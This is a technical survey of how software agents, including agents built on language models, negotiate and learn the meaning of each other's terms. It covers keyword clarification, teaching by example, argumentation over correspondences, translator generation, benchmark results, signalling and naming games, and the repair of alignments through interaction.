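In 2002, Bailin and Truszkowski, in *Ontology negotiation between intelligent information agents*, described a protocol for agents that search scientific archives. The messages are lists of keywords, such as "global warming" and "industry". An agent that receives a keyword does the following:

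1. It looks for the keyword in its own ontology. If the keyword is there, the agent carries on.
2. If not, it looks up synonyms in WordNet, an online dictionary of English word meanings, and checks its ontology for each of them.
3. If it finds one, it asks the sender to confirm that interpretation, because WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word and this may be the wrong sense.
4. If it finds none, it asks for clarification. The sender replies from its own ontology with a synonym, some more specific terms, a slightly more general term or a formal definition. The receiver interprets the reply by the same steps.

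Suppose the monitoring agent reports a link as "down" and the repair agent finds neither the word nor a synonym in its ontology. The repair agent asks what "down" means, and the monitoring agent offers the more general term "impaired". If WordNet gives "faulty" as a synonym of "impaired", the repair agent asks whether the link is faulty, and the monitoring agent confirms it. Either agent can then add what it has learned to its ontology so they don't have to repeat the exchange.

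Bailin and Truszkowski demonstrated the protocol with stand-ins for two real archives, one run by NASA and the other by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, but they give no success rate. Their agents must share quite a lot beforehand: the message language KQML, a set of message types for asking and clarifying, English keywords and WordNet.

The first step is a serious weakness, because the bank's execution agent would find "high-risk" in its own ontology and continue. In the last step, a definition from one agent may contradict one the other already holds, and in a sufficiently rich logic, no algorithm can always detect this. Bailin and Truszkowski let a term keep several alternative meanings, but they had not yet built a way to tell whether two agents use a word differently or believe different things about what it names.

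### Teaching by example, and only when necessary

Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues, in *Ontology Negotiation* (2007), avoid the first weakness by giving each term a prefix that names its owner. The bank's agents would start with two separate terms, "policy:high-risk" and "execution:high-risk", and have to find out how they relate. Each agent keeps its own ontology unchanged. Together they build a small third vocabulary, the *communication vocabulary*, which they use only in messages. Each agent privately records how its own terms relate to this vocabulary.

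To add a term to this vocabulary, an agent sends positive examples, which fall under the term, and negative examples, which don't. The receiver sorts the examples using its own terms, which it may combine with "and", "or" and "not". It concludes that the new term is no broader than its narrowest term that covers all the positive examples, and no narrower than its broadest term that covers none of the negative ones.

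Suppose the repair agent teaches "faulty" by sending the 40 faulty links as positive examples and the 160 working links as negative ones. The monitoring agent's narrowest term covering all 40 faulty links is "degraded or down". That term covers none of the 160 working links, so "faulty" must mean the same as "degraded or down".

Van Diggelen and colleagues assume that the agents send enough examples. If the repair agent sent only five faulty links, chosen at random, there would be about a 22 percent chance that none of them was down. With ten links, the chance falls to about 4 percent. If none was down, the monitoring agent would conclude that "faulty" is no broader than "degraded". It could notice this particular error, because it would also conclude from the negative examples that "faulty" is at least as broad as "degraded or down", which contradicts the first conclusion.

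The paper also defines successful communication. Let *c* be the term the sender has in mind and *e* the term by which the receiver understands the message. The notation *c* ≤ *e* means that everything that falls under *c* also falls under *e*.

- Communication is *sound* if c ≤ e.
- It is *lossless* if *e* is also the narrowest such term in the receiver's ontology.

If the monitoring agent means "down" and the repair agent understands "faulty", the communication is sound because every link that is down is faulty. It is also lossless under this definition, because the repair agent has no narrower term that covers those links. The definition measures loss only against the receiver's vocabulary, which is why the property's full name is "subjectively lossless".

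The simplest way to guarantee both properties is to teach every term before using it, but then the communication vocabulary grows to include everything the agents have said. In a protocol that keeps the vocabulary smaller, the sender uses the narrowest shared term that covers its meaning, and the receiver either replies "OK" or asks for something more specific. For example, a car rental agent wants to tell a travel agent about a large recreational vehicle, and the only term they share is "vehicle". The travel agent has a narrower term of its own, "motorhome", and can't tell whether the rental agent means one, so it asks for a more specific term. The rental agent then teaches it "RV-large", which the travel agent places under "motorhome".

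The receiver also learns from what the sender did not say. If "motorhome" is in the shared vocabulary and the rental agent still says "vehicle", the travel agent can infer that the rental agent did not mean anything as specific as a motorhome. It then replies "OK". Van Diggelen and colleagues prove that whenever the receiver replies "OK" under this protocol, the communication was lossless in their sense. A third version of the protocol also deletes shared terms that newer ones have made redundant.

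This economy has a drawback in the network example. Once the agents share "faulty", the monitoring agent will report a link that is down as "faulty". The repair agent has no narrower term, so it replies "OK" and never learns the word "down", whether or not its job requires that detail. Suppose engineers can repair ten links that day and the repair agent picks them at random from the 40 faulty links. On average, only 10 × 10/40 = 2.5 of the links they repair will be down. If the agent could tell the two kinds of fault apart, they could repair all ten links that are down.

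The procedure also assumes that both agents can examine the same individual things, use the same names for them and sort them without error. Van Diggelen and colleagues met the first two conditions in a system for online news, where every article has a web address. The bank's agents could use payment numbers. Two merged telecoms companies might first have to discover that one firm's "link 17" is the other's "north ring 4".

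### Arguing over candidate correspondences

Companies may not want their agents to reveal their ontologies, because an ontology can contain commercial secrets. *Negotiating over Ontological Correspondences with Asymmetric and Incomplete Knowledge* (Payne and Tamma, 2014) describes a method in which agents keep their ontologies private and argue about correspondences between them instead. Each agent starts with its own list of candidate correspondences, collected from earlier encounters or from matching software, and gives each one a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The agents try to agree on a consistent set while disclosing as few candidates as possible.

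The agents judge a candidate by the average of their two beliefs in it, counting the belief as 0 if an agent has never heard of the candidate. They take turns asserting the undisclosed candidate they believe most. Because each agent works down from its strongest belief, the other knows an upper limit on that agent's belief in any candidate it has yet to assert. The other can therefore silently drop any candidate whose average could not reach an agreed threshold. When one agent asserts a candidate, the other can accept it, reject it or object by naming a rival that uses one of the same terms. At the end, the agents keep the candidate with the highest average, remove its rivals and continue down the list.

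In their example, Alice's terms are *a*, *b* and *c*, Bob's are *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the threshold is 0.45.

| Candidate | Alice's belief | Bob's belief | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = x | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | kept |
| b = x | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | removed as a rival of a = x |
| b = w | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | kept |
| b = z | 0.9 | unknown | 0.45 | removed as a rival of b = w |
| c = y | unknown | 0.2 | 0.10 | rejected |
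| a = z | 0.1 | unknown | 0.05 | rejected |

Alice first proposes b = z, her strongest candidate. Bob doesn't have this correspondence, which halves its score, and he objects with b = x, which scores higher. Alice counters with a = x, which scores higher still. Bob then proposes b = w, and the two agents settle on a = x and b = w, so Alice has given up the correspondence she believed most. This is the right result if b = z is false. But a true correspondence that only one agent knows can never score above 0.5, however strong that agent's evidence.

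Payne and Tamma tested the method on seven ontologies about organising conferences, which form 21 pairs. They gave each agent the output of eight matching programs, and the agent's belief in a correspondence was the share of programs that had found it. On average, 64 percent of a single program's correspondences were correct (its precision), and it found 56 percent of the correct ones (its recall). With a low threshold of 3/16, the two agents reached 61 percent precision and 68 percent recall. With a high threshold of 14/16, they reached 91 percent precision and 48 percent recall. On average, each agent disclosed only about 17 percent of its candidates.

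These agents need a common set of dialogue moves, names for each other's terms and, most importantly, candidate correspondences that someone has already found. In 2016, Santos, Tamma and colleagues presented a dialogue that lets agents agree on a correspondence without knowing each other's ontologies beforehand.

The argument is also limited to "same as" correspondences, and each term can appear in only one. For the network agents, "degraded = faulty" and "down = faulty" would conflict. If they accepted the second, the monitoring agent would have no translation for its 30 degraded links. Both terms are in fact narrower than "faulty", but neither agent can propose that relation.

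### Building a translator with language models

Agents built on language models can also exchange explanations, counterexamples and documents. *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems* (Janz, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this ability to produce a *translator*, fixed code or rules that convert one agent's messages into the other's form. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that lapses after six months unless renewed. The version of July 6, 2026 sets out five steps.

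First, each agent makes its ontology explicit, because a message format contains one only implicitly. The monitoring agent's format might have a status field with three permitted values and a programmer's comment that "degraded" means more than 1 percent of traffic lost. The agent writes out what these imply about links and their states. It can also tie its terms to published reference lists, where they exist, so that the other agent has fixed points to start from.

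Next, the agents describe their terms to each other, give examples and counterexamples, and ask a human expert where necessary. For example, the repair agent might ask about a link that loses 3 percent of its traffic and learn that the monitoring agent calls it "degraded", whereas the repair agent would call it "faulty". The agents record the correspondences they agree on and the evidence for each decision.

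In the third step they generate the translator. For the network, it would contain these rules:

- From monitoring to repair: "working" becomes "working", and "degraded" and "down" both become "faulty".
- From repair to monitoring: "working" becomes "working", and "faulty" becomes "degraded or down".

In the fourth step, validation, the agents by default translate sample messages into the other format and back, then compare the result with the original. This translator fails this test because "down" becomes "faulty" and comes back as "degraded or down". A successful round trip would show that the information survived, but not that the repair agent acts on it as the monitoring agent expects.

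Finally, the agents reopen the conversation when validation or later use exposes a defect, or when either format changes. Suppose engineers switch off a link for planned maintenance. The monitoring agent calls it "down", the translator passes it on as "faulty", and the repair agent sends a crew to a link that needs no repair. If no sample message covered maintenance, the agents could discover the problem only through use. They would then add an exception.

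### Why the models talk first and then stop

The language models work out the translation during the conversation, and ordinary code then translates the messages. If the conversation takes 500 model calls and the network sends a million status messages a day, the translator needs those 500 calls only once, while having a model interpret every message would take a million calls a day.

Fixed code also translates the same message the same way every time, and an engineer can read it before it is deployed. A mistake in one rule will affect every message the rule translates until someone notices, but correcting that rule fixes the problem for all such messages. A model that interprets messages one by one may make scattered errors that are harder to trace.

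Fixed rules cannot handle a message nobody foresaw. If the monitoring agent starts to report links as "flapping" (going up and down repeatedly), the translator has no rule for the word. Janz and colleagues therefore accept live translation of unforeseen messages by a model, as a complement to the fixed rules.

### When one agent lacks a concept

The translator above loses the difference between "degraded" and "down" because the repair agent has no way to express it. In Janz and colleagues' approach, an agent in this position first checks whether it lacks the concept or only a word for it. If the repair agent already ranked its faults as urgent and routine, for example, it might only need to match "down" with "urgent". If it lacks the concept, it has four options.

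It can refuse the concept. This takes little effort and leaves its ontology unchanged, and the monitoring agent at least learns that the distinction was not conveyed. But the monitoring agent then can't communicate something that may be essential.

It can apply a policy its operator set in advance, such as treating every unfamiliar fault state as the most serious one it knows. This is sensible where a clear operational rule exists, because the result is predictable and needs no discussion. In the network, however, that policy would leave all 40 links in one category.

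An agent can refer the question to an engineer, who will know that a link carrying no traffic matters more than one losing 3 percent of its traffic, and who can take responsibility for the decision. But if the agents refer every such case, they save the engineer little work.

The agent can instead extend its own ontology, adding "degraded" and "down" as two kinds of "faulty". Janz and colleagues prefer this if the other agent's descriptions are good enough, because it keeps the information. They prefer to apply a policy if clear rules govern the case, and to escalate if neither the descriptions nor the rules are sufficient. They also require that someone authorise each extension and that auditors can inspect it afterwards.

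After the extension, the monitoring agent's reports pass through the translator and back unchanged. Some loss remains in the other direction. If a customer reports a fault by telephone, the repair agent may know only that the link is faulty, so the most specific report it can truthfully send is "degraded or down". If the monitoring agent's format allows only a single value, the translator has to guess. On that morning's figures, "degraded" would be wrong for 10 of the 40 faulty links and "down" for 30. "Degraded" would be wrong less often, but its errors would all be on links that carry no traffic.

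An extension of this kind may also have less effect than it seems to. Van Diggelen and colleagues kept each agent's ontology fixed because the agent's stored facts and reasoning depend on it. If the repair agent's scheduling rules mention only "faulty", adding two words beneath it will not send anyone to the dead links first unless someone also revises the rules.

Janz and colleagues advise agents to extend their vocabularies only as far as the exchange requires. In one of their examples, an auditor asks whether the equipment behind a service is in a certain region. The agents add just enough vocabulary to answer and may drop it afterwards.

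### What the proposal has not shown

Janz and colleagues report no experiments and describe their three use cases as sketches. Janz, Yu and colleagues (2026) walk through a demonstration in *Reasoning Agents, Rethought Data Structures*, their slides for a meeting in Vienna that year. In the demonstration, two agents describe the same optical network in different standard formats. The slides give no error rate and no count of how often a person had to step in.

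The demonstration does show how a conversation can avoid a false match. The agents first compare names and link "NodeEdgePoint" in one format with "tunnel-termination-point" in the other. They then compare definitions and a typical example of each, and reject the match because the second term means the head of a tunnel, not the end of a link. They also accept a match between "node-rule-group" and "connectivity-matrix", which have no word in common but have similar definitions. In a separate step, they work out which individual devices are the same, using shared keys, attributes and position in the network. This step supplies the common names for individuals that van Diggelen and colleagues had to assume.

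The draft also requires agents to recognise differences that no description can resolve, and to report them instead of inventing a correspondence. A confident wrong correspondence does more damage than an admitted gap. This requirement may be the hardest to meet, since Su and Cardie's models usually answered even questions they could recognise as ambiguous. An agent that behaved the same way would probably find some counterpart for every term, and the draft does not explain how to train an agent to avoid this or test whether it does.

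### Keeping a common core

*Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Internet-Draft, April 2026) takes a more traditional approach. It requires all agents to support a common core ontology with six classes: agent, capability, intent, task, context and semantic profile. The semantic profile is sent with a message and specifies which ontology, and which version of it, the receiver should use to interpret the message. It can also fix the sense of an ambiguous word. For example, a request to translate a technical document can specify that "LLM" means "large language model" and not the law degree "Master of Laws". Software can reject a profile that declares computer science as its domain but gives the legal sense.

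Before a task begins, the agents compare profiles. If both name the same ontology in compatible versions, they have a "direct match" and can proceed. If the ontologies differ but a table of correspondences exists, they have a "mapped match". Otherwise they reject the task or use a fallback. In one example, one agent needs "radiology-report-summary", another offers "clinical-note-summarize", and a table links the two with a confidence of 0.91.

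A common core makes these checks quick and repeatable, and agents that support it can state what they want done without first negotiating what a task is. But the core covers only the general form of a task. "Degraded" and "faulty" would belong to separate network ontologies, so the agents would still need a table to connect them. Zhang and colleagues recommend building the table by comparing names, structure and behaviour, but they do not describe how agents could do this in conversation. Their sample table records only which term maps "from" and which maps "to", so it cannot show that "down" is narrower than "faulty".

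The direct match is a bigger concern, because it has the same weakness as a locked schema. The bank's agents could both declare "bank-risk 1.0" and pass the check, while one still flags 80 payments and the other 60. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in promising "deterministic semantic interoperability". Their rules for choosing between rival mappings also oddly put local policy first, then the higher confidence score, and a user's explicit choice last, although a user who corrects a mapping usually has a reason.

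Janz and colleagues suggest publishing thin reference lexicons, a compromise between a common core and no common reference at all. Each entry would have an identifier, the usual names, a broad class, a definition and one typical example. Agents would keep their own ontologies and link their terms to these entries. Such a lexicon specifies less than an ontology, but the definition and example exposed the false match in the demonstration.

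### How well language models find correspondences

All these proposals depend on agents recognising which terms correspond. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared software for this task for 20 years. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 systems. Two of them show what language models add. LogMapLLM is a version of LogMap, an established logic-based program, that uses a language model, Gemini 2.5, only for correspondences that LogMap leaves uncertain. Agent-OM uses language-model agents throughout. Its developers used a commercial model and supplied the results themselves, according to OAEI (2025). The table gives F1 scores as percentages and includes Matcha, a strong machine-learning system, for comparison.

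| Vocabularies | LogMap | LogMapLLM | Agent-OM | Matcha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and mouse anatomy | 88.1 | 89.9 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| Diseases, first pair | 86.7 | 90.7 | 75.3 | 81.4 |
| Diseases, second pair | 58.9 | 62.6 | 37.5 | 61.7 |
| Parts of the body | 65.1 | 68.2 | – | 64.1 |
| Drugs | 74.5 | 76.0 | 44.6 | 75.2 |
| Tumours | 73.6 | 78.2 | 21.1 | 66.5 |
| Organising conferences | 64 | – | 61 | 63 |
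| Digital humanities | 48 | – | 43 | 64 |

A language model evidently helps when it judges doubtful cases for a conventional program. LogMapLLM beat LogMap by 1.5 to 4.6 points on all six tasks both attempted. On anatomy, the whole gain came from precision, which rose from 91.7 to 96.4 percent, while recall fell slightly. The model was good at rejecting wrong correspondences, but it did not add ones that LogMap had missed.

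Agent-OM's results varied much more. It came second of 11 systems on anatomy but scored only 21.1 on tumours. On conferences it did little better than a simple comparison of spellings, which scored 56. It did have an advantage across languages, with the highest average of any system on archaeological vocabularies in English, French, German and Italian, though that average was only 33.

The digital humanities tasks may be the best guide, because agents that negotiate will mostly have small, local vocabularies and some of the vocabularies in those tasks have fewer than 100 terms. On those tasks, 88 percent of the correspondences that Agent-OM proposed were correct, but it found only 31 percent of those it should have found. Newer models would probably do better, but these systems could read both ontologies in full, which two companies' agents often cannot do. The anatomy task has also been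 in use since 2007, so a language model may have seen the answers in training.

The same evaluation shows how reliable an agent's answers must be for a matching program to benefit from them. In one test, programs could ask a simulated expert whether a correspondence was right. On anatomy, LogMap scored 88.0 without asking, 91.2 when every answer was correct, and 88.1 when one answer in five was wrong. Another program, ALIN, rose from 91.3 to 93.2 with correct answers, but when one in ten was wrong it scored 90.9, below its score without asking. The simulated expert's errors were random, unlike those of an agent that understands a word differently.

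Most of these tasks only require matching pairs of terms that mean the same. *Complex* correspondences, which involve more than two terms, as in "faulty is the same as degraded or down", are much harder for systems to find. Only Matcha entered the conference version of the complex task, and none of the complex correspondences it proposed was correct.

In 2025 the organisers added a track for relations other than "same as", which a search for exact equivalents would miss. The track's reference answers for two widely used product classifications, GPC and UNSPSC, contain 19,620 links between their categories. Only 255 (1.3 percent) are exact equivalents. In another 1,627, one category is broader than the other, and in the remaining 17,738 the two overlap. Between the classifications ETIM and eClass, by contrast, about 64 percent of the links are exact. Agents that meet for the first time don't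 know how closely their vocabularies match, so they need to be able to say "narrower than" and "overlaps with" from the start.

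## Learning another agent's words from the results of interaction

In every procedure so far, the agents can discuss their words by asking for definitions, sending labelled examples or arguing about correspondences. Some agents have no language for this. Suppose a monitoring agent can send a repair agent only two signals, K1 and K2, and nobody has decided what either means. The agents can still observe what happens after each signal and adjust how they use it.

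### Signalling and naming games

The simplest case is the *signalling game*, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both get a reward if the act suits the state. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) studies players who choose each option with a probability proportional to the reward it has earned so far.

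This rule is easy to work through with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, containing balls labelled with signals. The receiver has one urn for each signal, containing balls labelled with acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. A player chooses by drawing a ball at random from the urn for the current state or signal, then putting it back. After a success, each player adds to that urn another ball of the kind it drew. After a failure, nothing changes.

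Suppose links are "working" or "down" equally often, and the repair agent can either wait or send a crew.

| Round | Link | Signal | Act | Balls added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | K2 | crew | K2 to the sender's "down" urn, "crew" to the receiver's K2 urn |
| 2 | working | K2 | crew | none, because the act was wrong |
| 3 | working | K1 | wait | K1 to the sender's "working" urn, "wait" to the receiver's K1 urn |
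| 4 | down | K2 | crew | the same as in round 1 |

The sender's "down" urn now holds three K2 balls and one K1 ball, and the receiver's K2 urn holds three "crew" balls and one "wait" ball. The chance of success in the next round has risen from 50 to about 59 percent. K2 is coming to mean "down", but with different luck it could have come to mean "working", which would serve just as well.

Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that players of this kind eventually reach a perfect code when there are two states, two signals and two acts. In larger games, the players can end up with an imperfect code. With three states and three signals, the sender might use two signals for "working" and the third for both "degraded" and "down". The receiver then acts correctly in only two-thirds of rounds, and Hu and colleagues prove that the players can settle on such a code permanently.

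These players also learn a compound message only as a whole. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) gives an example in which one sender signals the type of a professor's clothes and another signals the colour. A standard receiver learns what to do for each pair of signals, so if it loses the colour signal, it can no longer use the type signal either. Freeborn's modified receiver learns from each signal separately, so it can still use the one it has.

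Luc Steels's *naming game* models how a whole population comes to share a name. *Diversity, competition, extinction* (2010) describes the original version, in which agents with bodies see objects and invent names for them. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (2017) reduces the game to a single object and a list of words for each agent. A speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer doesn't know the word, it adds it to its list. If the hearer knows the word, both agents delete every other word from their lists.

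Take three agents, P, Q and R:

1. P invents "wabo" and says it to Q, who adds it.
2. R invents "tiki" and says it to Q, who now has both words.
3. Q says "tiki" to R, who knows it, so Q deletes "wabo".
4. Q says "tiki" to P, who now has both words.

If R next says "tiki" to P, P deletes "wabo" and all three agree. *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (2008) reports simulations with 1,000 agents in which the lists first grow and then shrink until every agent has the same single word. No central authority chooses the word, but the speaker and hearer must be able to tell that they are naming the same object, for example by pointing.

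### Learning from what a task allows

Agents that communicate over a network usually have nothing to point at, but they may both know how a task should proceed. Atencia and Schorlemmer used this knowledge in *An Interaction-Based Approach to Semantic Alignment* (2012). In their example, a customer's agent asks a travel agent for "accommodation", but the travel agent's word is "hotel". The travel agent expects a request for either a flight or a hotel at that point, so it guesses one and continues. If both agents later report that the dialogue is complete, the travel agent counts the guess as successful, and over time it favours the meanings that have often succeeded. In tests on five artificial dialogues, agents needed at most 256 conversations to reach about an 80 percent chance of success.

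These agents learn nothing from failed conversations, because they can't tell which guess was wrong. They must also agree on the exact order of messages, and what they learn applies to only one task. *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2017) replaces the fixed order with rules about what an agent may say, and lets agents learn across many tasks.

In one example, an English-speaking customer orders a drink from an Italian-speaking waiter. The waiter must ask once what the customer wants to drink. The customer can name a drink only after that question, and can't order both beer and wine. If the customer orders beer, the waiter must ask what size. Both agents know these rules in their own words, and each word in one vocabulary has exactly one counterpart in the other. They have no way to tell each other whether a conversation went well.

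The waiter keeps a weight ω(f, w), its confidence that the foreign word *f* means its own word *w*. The weights for each foreign word add up to 1, and they start out equal if the waiter knows nothing. When the waiter hears a new word, it does the following:

1. It lists its own words that the rules allow at this point, leaving out any it has already matched with another foreign word in this conversation.
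2. It adopts the listed word with the highest weight, choosing at random if there is a tie.
3. It updates the weight of that word and of every word whose weight was at least as high.
4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

If the rules allow no reading at all, the waiter ends the conversation. In the *simple strategy*, the update in step 3 is:

ω becomes ω + 0.3ω if the rules allow the word at this point

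ω becomes ω − 0.3ω if they do not

Suppose the waiter has seven words and has just asked what the customer wants. The customer says "water", and the rules allow only the three drinks as a reply. Later the customer orders for a child, under rules that forbid alcohol, and says "water" again. The table shows the weights as percentages.

| Waiter's word | At the start | After the first order | After the child's order |
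|---|---|---|---|
| acqua (water) | 14.3 | 19.4 | 26.8 |
| birra (beer) and vino (wine), each | 14.3 | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| the other four words, each | 14.3 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The waiter could not tell the drinks apart after the first order, but it could after the second because the rules were different. The other four words gained slightly in weight only because the waiter did not update them the second time and then rescaled all the weights.

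The simple strategy sometimes punishes a correct pairing. Suppose the waiter has misread "water" as "vino", and the customer then says "beer". Reading this as "birra" would break the rule against ordering both beer and wine, so the waiter lowers its confidence in "birra", although its mistake was about the earlier word. In the *reasoning strategy*, the waiter checks which rule the reading would break and divides the blame between the two pairings:

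ω(beer, birra) becomes ω(beer, birra) − r × ω(water, vino)

ω(water, vino) becomes ω(water, vino) − r × ω(beer, birra)

Here *r* is 1 divided by the vocabulary size, or 1/7. If the waiter's confidence is 0.6 that "beer" means "birra" and 0.2 that "water" means "vino", the first pairing loses about 5 percent of its weight and the second, which the waiter trusted less, loses about 40 percent.

Some rules, such as a ban on ordering wine, concern only one word. A reading that breaks such a rule must be wrong, so its weight drops to zero. In the child's order, the waiter would have ruled out "birra" and "vino" immediately. But if the rule involves something the waiter said, the waiter can't know how the customer understood it, so the waiter only reduces the new pairing's weight by the fraction *r*.

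Agents can use either strategy to learn from scratch or to repair correspondences they already have. For repair, they convert these correspondences into starting weights, none of which is 0 or 1, so that later experience can overturn any correspondence.

Chocron and Schorlemmer found no suitable real data, so they generated random sets of rules for vocabularies of ten words and translated each set into a second vocabulary. Pairs of agents then held 200 conversations, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows how many conversations the agents needed to reach an F1 score of 0.8, at which point they still had about two words in ten wrong.

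| Rules in each task | Simple strategy | Reasoning strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | not reached in 200 | 139 |
| 8 | 187 | 87 |
| 10 | 101 | 57 |
| 12 | 47 | 33 |

With more rules, fewer interpretations are possible at each point, so the agents learn more from each message. The reasoning strategy helped most when the agents had little information, either because there were few rules or because they started with poor correspondences (20 percent precision and recall). Learning slowed as the agents improved, because they learn mostly from mistakes and were making fewer.

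The method doesn't yet suit large vocabularies. An agent has to check each possible message against all the rules, which was so slow with 80 words that the researchers gave up on that experiment. The method also assumes that every word has an exact counterpart, which excludes cases where one agent's "faulty" covers both "degraded" and "down" in the other's vocabulary.

A more serious problem is that the rules, like a locked schema, limit when an agent may use a word but not which cases the word covers. The bank's agents could grow more confident with every exchange that they mean the same thing by "high-risk" while 20 payments went unflagged.

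### Repairing correspondences after a failure

Agents can test what a word covers by classifying the same objects. *First experiments in cultural alignment repair (extended version)* (Euzenat, 2014) describes a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and size, and each agent has its own hierarchy of classes based on some of these features. The agents share a public list of correspondences between their classes, which starts random and mostly wrong. In each round, one agent picks an object and asks another to classify it. The first agent translates the answer using the list and compares the result with its own classification. If the object can't belong to both classes, the round fails and the agent repairs the correspondence it used.

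Suppose the list contains "small = black". If the object is a small black triangle, the round succeeds even though the correspondence is wrong. With a small white triangle it fails, and the agent can make one of three repairs:

- *Delete* removes the correspondence.
- *Replace* keeps the half that this object has not disproved, "black is narrower than small".
- *Add* does the same and also records that "small" is narrower than the class directly above "black", which here is "all objects".

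In *Interaction-Based Ontology Alignment Repair with Expansion and Relaxation* (2017), Euzenat repeated the experiments with corrected reference answers and tested finer repairs. One of them, *refadd*, keeps the parts of the old correspondence that could still be true. After the failure with the white triangle, it keeps the possibility that small squares are black. It also links "small" to the lowest class above "black" that contains the triangle.

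The table gives results for four agents after 10,000 rounds. Recall counts every correct correspondence that follows logically from the list, so a list full of contradictions can score high. The success rate includes the early failures.

| Repair | Correspondences left | Success rate (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 24 | 11 | 89 |
| LogMap, without interaction | 29 | 51 | 24 | 29 |
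| Delete | 6 | 99 | 100 | 7 |
| Add | 33 | 98 | 80 | 39 |
| Refadd | 41 | 99 | 86 | 48 |
| Refadd with expansion and relaxation | 67 | 96 | 100 | 71 |

The result for "delete" shows that a high success rate can mean little. The six remaining correspondences only link one agent's "all objects" to another's. An agent that translates every answer as "an object" makes no mistakes but learns nothing about the object.

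LogMap, the matching program from the previous section, removes correspondences that contradict each other. It can't detect which of the remaining ones are false because it doesn't test them on objects. Such programs also need access to both ontologies, while the agents in this game know only the names of each other's classes. If both ontologies are accessible, logical repair can produce a useful record. The method in *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) gives a counterexample for every correspondence it rejects, and these counterexamples document where two government standards disagree.

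Some wrong correspondences survive because they never cause a failure. Agents use the most specific correspondence that applies, so a correct specific one can hide a wrong general one. Euzenat compares this to believing that all birds fly, except emus. To expose such errors, *relaxation* makes agents try a more general correspondence 20 percent of the time. *Expansion* lets an agent replace a discarded correspondence with a random one that the agents haven't already refuted. Together, they raised the precision of refadd to 100 percent and its recall to 71 percent, but the success rate fell slightly because the agents were testing more guesses.

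The number of rounds needed grows quickly with the size of the problem. In the 2014 experiments, three agents stopped making mistakes after about 300 rounds, four after about 1,700 and six after about 17,000. The ontologies also grew with each additional agent, so the increase isn't due to the number of agents alone. The last errors take longest to find because only a few objects reveal them.

van den Berg, Atencia and Euzenat (2020), in *Agent Ontology Alignment Repair through Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, examine which repairs are logically sound and sufficient. They compare the agents with perfect reasoners who draw every conclusion from the same exchange. All the repairs are correct in this sense except "add". The class directly above the failed one may also exclude the object, so "add" can introduce a correspondence that the agent already has reason to reject.

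None of the repairs is complete, because each discards some of what an agent could learn from the game. An agent that hears "small" learns something about that particular triangle, but a repair changes only the list of correspondences, so the agent does not retain that information. Agents can still reach the point of playing without mistakes using incomplete repairs, or even incorrect ones.

### Teaching one query by example

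Agents can learn much faster if one of them chooses the examples. In *Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System*, Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije (2023) imagine a PhD student who wants a database agent to list senior researchers. The student doesn't know how the database describes seniority, but the student and the agent know some of the same people. The student names pairs of researchers, one senior and one junior, and the agent searches its records for what distinguishes them.

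In the more robust of two methods, the database agent adds a point to each property that only the senior researcher has and subtracts a point from each property that both researchers have. Suppose that in the first pair, the senior researcher is an author and a committee member, and the junior one is only an author. "Committee member" gets 1 point and "author" gets −1. In the second pair, the senior researcher is a committee member and a chair, and the junior one is only an author. "Committee member" then has 2 points and "chair" has 1. The database agent adds up each person's points and returns everyone whose total is above zero. It would wrongly return someone who is only a chair until the student offers a pair in which both people are chairs.

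In this story, the student's supervisors act as an outside judge. They score the list but tell only the student the score. If the database agent knew the score, it could find the right list by trial and error without understanding the examples.

The researchers tested this with the conference ontologies that Payne and Tamma used, filled with data about people and papers. After a handful of examples, the answers reached more than 80 percent precision and about 90 percent recall. A stricter method, which used formal logic to work out which properties the query implied, lost recall as it received more examples, apparently because the databases were incomplete. The most informative examples were also more likely to look different in the two databases, so the teacher should expect some of them to fail.

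This is similar to the teaching by example that van Diggelen and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't require complete, error-free records. It needs common names for individuals and someone who can judge the answers.

### When agents meet only once

The table compares what agents need in order to learn in each of these ways.

| Setting | What agents already share | What reveals a wrong reading | Repetitions in the experiments |
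|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | the order of messages | the agents don't both finish | up to 256 conversations |
| Waiter and customer | the rules of the task | the rules forbid the reading | from 33 to more than 200 conversations |
| Classifying objects | the objects and the class names | the classes exclude each other | about 400 to 1,700 rounds for four agents |
| Teaching a query | some individuals and their names | a judge scores the answers | a handful of examples |

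Agents that meet only once have little chance to learn from repetition. A travel agent that has to guess whether "accommodation" means a flight or a hotel will be wrong half the time, and the customer may not come back. Agents that meet more often can still miss a difference in meaning if it rarely causes a visible failure. If it causes one in every 1,000 exchanges, two agents have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a failure in 100 exchanges.

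Mistakes also have to do little lasting harm. A waiter can replace a wrong drink, but a bank can't easily undo a payment to a fraudster. Chocron and Schorlemmer suggest a training phase before the real work, which helps if the other agent is available and the practice has no real consequences. An agent could also start with correspondences it learned from earlier partners, but these will mislead it if the new partner uses the words differently.

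Agents built on language models rarely need to start from nothing, because they can usually discuss their terms first. They could still use failures to correct a translator they have already negotiated, as in the example of the link that engineers switched off for maintenance. But this works only if someone notices the failure, and neither agent can see any failure caused by the bank's 20 unflagged payments.

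## How negotiation fails when agents hold different information

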